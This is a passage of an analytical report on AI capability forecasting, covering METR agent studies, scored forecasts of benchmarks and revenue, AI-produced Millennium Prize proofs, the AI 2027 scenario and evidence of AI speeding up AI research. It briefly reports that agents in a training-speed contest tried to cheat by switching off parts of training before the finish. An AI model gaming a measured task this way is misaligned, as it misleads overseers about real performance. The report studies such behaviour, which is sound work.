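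Six models then worked alone on a version of the program that people had already improved 78 times. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. At the human rate of improvement per dollar, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

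Training time in this contest is easy to measure, so poor results can't be due to a lack of clear feedback. Contestants told METR they had spent most of their hours on ideas that failed, which suggests the hard part was choosing what to try. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but many only adjusted existing settings. Agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

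A task can therefore be verifiable but still hard for agents, particularly once people have found most of the easy improvements. The study is weaker evidence about the present frontier, because METR did not test the newer models that came out soon afterwards. It also leaves out the usual arrangement, in which a researcher decides when to use an agent and which of its ideas to pursue. METR suggests that a researcher and an agent together could beat either alone, but in some of its earlier tests people with AI did worse than people without it.

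### What carries over to neighbouring work

Gains on tidy coding tasks have carried over to real research work to some extent. OpenAI's agents improved at both task lengths while benchmark scores were rising, and their 50% success time horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. Evaluation design improved too, from a much lower level. OpenAI's results by type of work have no earlier figures for comparison, so they show that agents do worse on inference code than on monitoring, but not whether the gap is narrowing.

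Benchmark gains carried over least to tasks where an agent had to decide which direction to pursue or when to abandon one. Reliability also lagged, even on fairly short tasks. When predicting performance on a related task, a forecaster should therefore start from a success rate measured on that task and take only the growth rate from a benchmark, with a wide range around it.

Suppose a software firm's agents perform as OpenAI's did in October, and the firm wants to know when they will complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time. The 80% horizon has to rise from 16 minutes to 120, which is almost three doublings. That takes about a year at the benchmark rate of four months per doubling, or about four and a half years at the rate in the table for 80% success. If 50% success is enough for the firm because its programmers can quickly spot a bad result, its agents can already do the work.

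Agents will probably do worse on a project whose client keeps changing the goal than on the firm's average task, since few of the successes above involved a changing goal. The firm could measure this by recording how often agents finish such projects and how often someone has to step in.

The closest evidence on whether AI systems can choose which product to build comes from designing evaluations and pursuing open research questions. These tasks also involve deciding what is worth doing, but METR's researchers can judge an evaluation by reading it, while a firm has to wait for sales to judge a product choice. If a model designed a useful evaluation, it would be somewhat more plausible that models could make good product choices, but a forecaster still couldn't tell when.

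## What scored forecasts got right and wrong

Anyone can check a forecast if the forecaster wrote down a question, a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Several groups have made such forecasts about AI since late 2024. Enough of their questions have resolved to compare forecasts of higher benchmark scores with forecasts of economic effects and of abilities that nobody had demonstrated.

### Gains on existing benchmarks

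Around the end of 2024, a publication called the AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, counts 421 forecasters. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They forecast the best score on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
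|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

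All five median forecasts were closer to the result than a forecast of no change would have been. On FrontierMath, the median missed by less than one percentage point, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 17. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was only slightly better, missing by 7 points rather than 9.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Few forecasters explained their reasoning, but based on those who did, Epoch AI thinks some judged the tasks to be hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because these would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks. Erdil recommends reasoning from a task's difficulty when AI does it very poorly or not at all. But AI already solved a third of the Cybench tasks, and reasoning from difficulty seems to have made the forecasts less accurate.

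Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores a year ahead about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Accuracy on these forecasts therefore doesn't show whose long-range view is right, because people who expect the same scores can still disagree about what those scores mean beyond the benchmarks.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a broader exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined the panel in August 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares its forecasts for the end of 2026 with what happened:

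| Measure | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Below Todd's | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |

Epoch AI reports 40.7%, which confirms the first FrontierMath figure. The four-hour horizon that Naam cites for Claude Mythos Preview is consistent with the last row of the table. The 94% figure and the LiveCodeBench Pro result rest on Todd's account. He finds that experts underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more.

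The AI Digest's readers had forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. About eight months later, most of the LEAP panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026, even though they had more information and were predicting a later date. The most likely reason is that different people took part, since subscribers to a newsletter about AI progress probably follow new results more closely.

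Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also treated every percentage point as equally hard to gain, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

On an S-curve, steady progress means equal yearly steps in ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. The best FrontierMath score was 2% just before o3 and 40.7% a year later, a step of 3.5. Nine more months at that rate would bring the score to about 90%, close to the 94% that Todd reports. A straight line through the same two percentages gives only about 70%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have found a yearly step of just 0.8 and predicted about 55%. The S-curve helps only if the forecaster picks the right starting point, and both starting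 points were reasonable at the end of 2025.

Even a precise question can be hard to score, as Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows. She predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, and she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, was still below her median. The speed alarmed her because going from about 5 hours to 12 took more than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year. In ten more months, the horizon would reach about 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, which is within her range, but about 68 hours if it doubled every four, which is well outside it. However, the February estimate had a wide interval, and its low end would mean there had been almost no progress.

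Cotra had better evidence in the individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. METR has since introduced a suite with longer tasks, so a year-end figure won't be strictly comparable with the one she set out to predict.

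### Abilities that nobody had shown

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models during 2025. OpenAI raises a rating when it judges that a model has reached a defined level of dangerous ability, so these questions come closer to being about new capabilities.

The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

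One way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and average the results, so that lower scores are better. The three forecasts averaged 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters harshly, but here they showed none of the skill they had shown on benchmarks.

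Forecasters got the biological question wrong partly because of its wording. A model qualified for the high rating if it either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that new kinds of threats would be hard for models, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they paid too little attention to the easier second condition, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met.

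AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about new abilities on a much larger scale since 2016. It ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the analysts removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

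Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps involve judgement, so the published dates depend partly on the analysts' choices.

The forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The equivalent year for the automation of every occupation was 2098. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions hardly changed over the first three rounds, so new wording doesn't explain the twelve-year drop between 2022 and 2023. The three revisions are weak evidence that the next will also be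 earlier, because three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Nobody will be able to score the dates themselves for years.

### A Millennium Prize problem, decades early

AI has apparently gained one of the abilities in the survey. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. Todd reports that the surveyed researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had solved one of the seven.

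Other forecasters had also thought this unlikely so soon. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

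The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an idealised three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In OpenAI's proof, a fluid starts at rest and blows up when an outside force pushes it. Clay's official wording of the problem allows such a force. Port says in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof.

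OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. The Lean version passes the check, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that they don't match. One lemma in the written proof is meant to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and therefore proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

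Bastounis and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 and a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², then asked the model to write that argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors unprompted and returned a valid proof. A reader who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

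They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

As of early December 2026, a computer has checked a proof of the result, but the written version still needs ordinary peer review. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. It considers a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and is generally accepted among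 mathematicians, and OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim one.

Later results make it less likely that the September announcement was a fluke:

- On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a blowup with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked it, and that the authors had not yet released a data file needed for a key step.
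- On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified both the statement and the proof within a day, although no person yet fully understands it.
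- OpenAI has a proof of part of a third problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom the company had convened accepted it on 10 November. The proof leaves the problem's other half, the "mass gap", untouched. The physicist Edward Witten guesses that this half is "pretty far off", which is a forecast that someone can now score.

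Whether the survey question has resolved depends on how much human help it allows. Port says mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents but did not contribute subject expertise. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper describes itself as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's unpublished drafts, and OpenAI denies it. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and says Claude often outpaced him afterwards. A strict judge could leave the question open, but the result is far ahead of what most forecasters expected.

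The researchers could have given a median date of 2054 and still thought 2026 possible. If they had given every year the same chance, the total by September 2026 would have been about 4%. On the same assumption, the LEAP experts who gave 81% by 2040 would have put about 10% on the first year. Giving a 4% chance to something that then happened is a bad miss, but it is only one event, because the later proofs came from similar models within three months.

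The reasoning behind the miss is more useful to a forecaster than the date. Todd thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight. In this report's terms, he treated an open problem as a new capability at step 4 or 5, but it turned out to behave more like a harder case at step 2. Mathematics may be unusual because a computer can check a finished proof even if no person can follow it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs are therefore weak evidence about product choice.

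### Revenue, work and public concern

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest asked them to predict the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income, scaled up to a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The forecasts were too low partly because they started from an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in one year.

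LEAP's members made the same kind of mistake. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. The surge in revenue is consistent with this, since $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion annual US economy.

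Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, analysed AI questions from an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Forecasters have therefore underestimated benchmark progress more than once, but their errors about money have changed direction, so they have less reason to correct for those.

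### Forecasts that were too fast

The leaders of AI companies top Todd's short list of people who expected too much. As a rule of thumb, he says, whatever they predicted within six months took six to 18 months, which he calls only a little too optimistic. But if longer forecasts were off by the same factor of three, something a leader promised in three years could arrive six years late.

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, is the best-known fast forecast. Todd says events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, citing a blog update from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario. At that rate, an event the scenario places 30 months after its start would take 33 to 43 months, and later events would be delayed by more.

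The scenario erred in both directions, which the single percentage doesn't show. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. He adds that the scenario describes the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later, so progress somewhat slower than the scenario is roughly what they expected. The grade covers only the scenario's early period. The scenario's boldest claims concern 2027 and after, and a good match on revenue and benchmarks so far is little evidence for them.

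The AI Digest's forecasters overestimated how quickly public concern about technology would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. A few had forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would make AI a prominent concern. Their SWE-bench Verified forecast was also too high. Some had argued that scores climb quickly in the middle of an S-curve, reasoning that would have worked for FrontierMath a year later.

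Todd now thinks he may also have overshot with his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, though that figure lies within his stated range.

### Why a short record can mislead

Nearly all of these forecasts cover 2025 and 2026, and many depended on whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 thought the trend was as likely to continue as to fade, and placed ten forecasts halfway between the two outcomes. When the trend continued, all ten proved too slow because of that one uncertainty. Todd describes his own early forecasts in nearly these terms. Anyone who now corrects every forecast upward because "almost everyone underestimated it" is assuming that the next two years will resemble the last two.

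Long-range questions add another bias because they can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose researchers correctly give each of 20 milestones a 5% chance of happening by 2026. On average, one will have happened by then. Someone who scores only that one and ignores the other 19 will conclude that researchers' forecasts are decades too slow. The Millennium problem may be an example of this.

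Questions with near deadlines avoid the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, lists several milestones that researchers thought at least 50% likely by 2028. They include building a payment-processing website from scratch and producing a song that listeners can't distinguish from a new song by a popular musician. In 2028 someone can score every forecast on the list, including those that failed.

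Organisers also prefer questions that they can settle with a number, so the record is full of benchmark scores and revenue. Human-level AI is harder to settle because people define it differently. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, cites a colleague who knew of at least five working definitions. None of the resolved questions above was about whether a system can run a project whose client keeps changing the goal, or choose a product that sells. Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores are weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast those abilities.

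Sempere also warns that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of striking in any year. If it strikes in the fiftieth year, a forecaster who said 2% every year has a total squared error of 0.98, and one who said 0% has a total of 1. The forecaster who said 0% had the better score for 49 years and is only slightly behind after the catastrophe. Sudden new abilities pose the same difficulty. A few years of scores can show who is good at extending a trend, but they can hardly distinguish someone who gives a rare breakthrough a sensible probability from someone who has never considered it.

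## Scenarios and models that chain several new capabilities together

Some of the most widely read AI forecasts depend on several new capabilities arriving one after another. Each step may be plausible alone, but the forecast comes true only if all of them happen roughly on time.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 the company has a system that codes better than any person, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any person. By the end of the year it has superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at every kind of mental work.

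The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, then threw the draft away and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a team member, says a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

### From coding tests to an automated coder

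The team, now called the AI Futures Project, has since built a model that estimates probabilities for these dates. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached the time horizon an automated coder would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his estimate of that required horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

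A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. It starts from the four-hour horizon that Naam cites for early 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 5.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.4 | early 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| 1 year | 9.0 | spring 2029 | spring 2030 |
| 3 years | 10.6 | autumn 2029 | early 2031 |
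| 10 years | 12.3 | spring 2030 | late 2031 |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months, while the faster doubling time brings it forward by more than a year.

Even with both changes, the table gives a date almost a year later than Kokotajlo's median. Much of the difference probably comes from an assumption the table leaves out, that the doublings will get shorter. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, nine doublings take about 24 months instead of 36, and the one-year horizon arrives in spring 2028. Choosing a three-year horizon instead would then change the date by only about two months. The same assumption makes the horizon infinite after 40 months, so a forecaster should have a reason, independent of the curve, for choosing 10%.

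AI Futures Project accepts these weaknesses. In its August 2026 update it notes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. It now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide and D is the doubling time, the wait is

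D × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. The first row below uses all three, and each of the other rows changes one of them:

| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
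| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Requirement is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 months | early 2030 |

The requirement now matters much less, which improves on the horizon method, but the other two inputs are hard to measure. The uplift of 4 comes from an informal survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and the 1.2 is the top of the range from an experiment by METR. METR (2026) considers its result unreliable and probably too low, because many developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once.

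The doubling time is based largely on two staff surveys, seven months apart, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't quite the same quantity. Taken at face value, they give a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo raises this to 3.5 months because the newest model was above its long-term trend, then to five, partly in deference to colleagues. The method is therefore an extrapolation in form, but its starting point and slope both come from judgement.

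A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods give similar dates, and Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The increase should be small, because the same person chose the inputs to all three and already had a date in mind. The project's members concede that bias may have affected the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

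The forecast dates in the August update are slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, which Halstead lowered to allow for unknown problems. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry in September to slow down, so the dates could be too early even if the forecasts are right about the technology.

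### From an automated coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* treats coding as only one part of AI research, so automating it leaves other problems to solve. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. The company still has to decide which experiments to run on its limited supply of chips.

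AI researchers call skill at these decisions research taste. Two main numbers represent it in the model. One is how much more progress a top researcher gets from the same experiments than a typical one, which Lifland raised from 3.7 to 4 in August. The other is how quickly AI's taste improves as its other abilities grow. He also raised this number, after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts.

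That evaluation used tasks with checkable answers. METR's tests of evaluation design and the Princeton-led experiment on open research questions came closer to real choices of direction, and agents did much worse in both. A forecaster who relies on the P-Zero result is extrapolating from a verifiable task to one that requires judgement. Using a quiz on past product launches to predict whether AI can choose a product that sells would involve the same extrapolation.

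The next milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence follows. The steps of the chain depend on quite different amounts of evidence:

| Step | What forecasters extrapolate | What they assume | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agents to an automated coder | Time horizons, coding uplift, revenue | These measures keep tracking what a company needs from its engineers | Doubling time, and whether it shrinks |
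| Automated coder to automated researcher | Early tests of research taste | Taste on checkable tasks carries over to open questions | How fast taste improves |
| Automated researcher to top expert in nearly everything | Past returns to AI research | Skill in AI research leads to skill in other fields | How quickly new ideas get harder to find |
| Top expert to superintelligence | No measurements of such systems | Progress continues well past the human range | The same, plus the supply of chips |

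Small changes to the model's structure can greatly change the later rows. Until August, it left out the fact that a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Adding this step made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. Halstead made further corrections by hand. He assumes a 25% chance that unknown delays stretch the period between an automated coder and a top expert in nearly everything to at least six months. He also caps the length of this period in many of the model's runs, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production.

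### Multiplying the probabilities

If a chain has five steps and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of completing it is

0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.168,

or about 17%. The result is sensitive to small changes in confidence. At 60% per step it falls to 8%, and at 80% it rises to 33%.

There may also be more than one way to reach the same end. AI systems with poor research taste, for instance, might make up for it by running far more experiments. If a second route is as likely as the first and independent of it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

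1 − (1 − 0.168)<sup>2</sup> = 0.308,

or about 31%.

Neither figure is reliable, mainly because the steps share causes. Suppose current methods are equally likely to have a long way to go or to be close to their limits. In the first case each step has a 90% chance, and in the second it has 50%. The average for a single step is still 70%, but the chance of completing all five is now 31%, because success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

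A second route helps less under these conditions because the two routes tend to fail together. It raises the total probability from 31% to 45%, whereas an independent route would have raised it to 53%. Forecasters who multiply probabilities as if they were independent can therefore underestimate the chain's probability and overestimate how much a second route helps.

Routes to the outcome that nobody has listed can only raise its total probability. A critic can also make almost any prediction look very unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability below 3%, but when a step is split in two, each half should be more likely than the whole step was. A forecaster can guard against this by also estimating the final outcome directly, then finding out why the two estimates differ.

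The probability of the exact story in *AI 2027* is much lower than any of these figures, since it also specifies months, companies and governments. In RAND's review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating their dates as point estimates. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the review proposes choosing AI scenarios the same way, by whether they are plausible, consequential and demanding to prepare for.

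This is sensible advice for planners, but it doesn't remove the need to forecast. There are far more plausible and consequential scenarios than anyone can prepare for, so people still need rough probabilities to choose among them. The review partly addresses this by recommending independent tests of the models behind the scenarios. It also proposes observable signs that should make people reconsider longer timelines, such as agents completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

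### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most disputed link in the chain is from better AI to faster AI research. The most direct evidence so far is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress had become about twice as fast. According to Infobae, METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though that share is highly uncertain.

The two estimates together give the size of AI's effect. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2 times its old rate. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, or 1.2 and 2.1 times as fast at the two ends of METR's range.

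Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double their estimate a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own gains.

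Another estimate is based on output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that researchers' total output must have more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and his assumption about the code is a weak point because AI systems can easily write more code than a task needs.

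A large gain for each researcher can also produce only a modest gain for the company. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that staff working four times as fast at everything would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast, because they would still share the same chips. If the relationship is a power law, a 1.6-fold gain in labour would make progress 1.2 times as fast, and a 12-fold gain would make it 2.7 times as fast.

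Greenblatt considered a fourfold gain very unlikely when he wrote. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Greenblatt's estimate as about 1.6. But Greenblatt added that if he came to believe in the fourfold gain, his median forecast for an automated coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3. METR's central estimate implies an effect almost exactly the size he associated with that gain. Anyone who shares his reasoning therefore has to either forecast an automated coder much sooner or find a reason to doubt METR's estimate.

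Naam gives two possible reasons for doubt. He points out that, in the public record, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which is easier than moving the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave open how much came from AI.

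METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This contradicts Imas and Garicano less than it seems to, because a company can also buy more chips for experiments, hire more researchers and pay for more data. Outsiders would need to know how each of these grew to settle the matter, but they have only the redacted version of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too.

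The unreleased models in METR's data also changed how actual progress compares with *AI 2027*. In August, the AI Futures Project found that AI's contribution to research was further behind the scenario than most of the project's other measures. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold speed-up was several months ahead of the scenario. The gap between these assessments shows how much forecasts of this step depend on companies' private information.

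### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, the pace may not keep rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow, and AI has long had such loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI is enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The paper derives the conditions for this from elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. It objects to treating full automation of research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

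A simple growth model shows why it may not be. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so software that is twice as good provides twice the research effort. Doubling the effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because many experiments overlap or wait for the same chips. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out. If each doubling of software quality makes the next improvements 1.4 times as hard, the net effect on speed is

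1.5/1.4 = 1.07,

so every doubling comes a little faster than the last and the acceleration sustains itself. If the next improvements are 1.6 times as hard, the result is 0.94, and progress gradually slows even though no person is involved.

If people still do part of the work, doubling software quality might raise total research effort by only half. Progress would then speed up by a factor of about 1.27, too little to offset ideas being 1.4 times as hard to find. AI would contribute a lot to research, but the acceleration would fade once the company stopped adding chips and staff.

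METR's estimate is consistent with all three cases, because Anthropic's other inputs were growing throughout. A sudden improvement in methods can also steepen a trend without any feedback. Epoch AI attributes the faster progress after 2024 to reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. The clearest test would be whether a company's models improved faster than before in a year when its supply of chips and researchers stayed flat.

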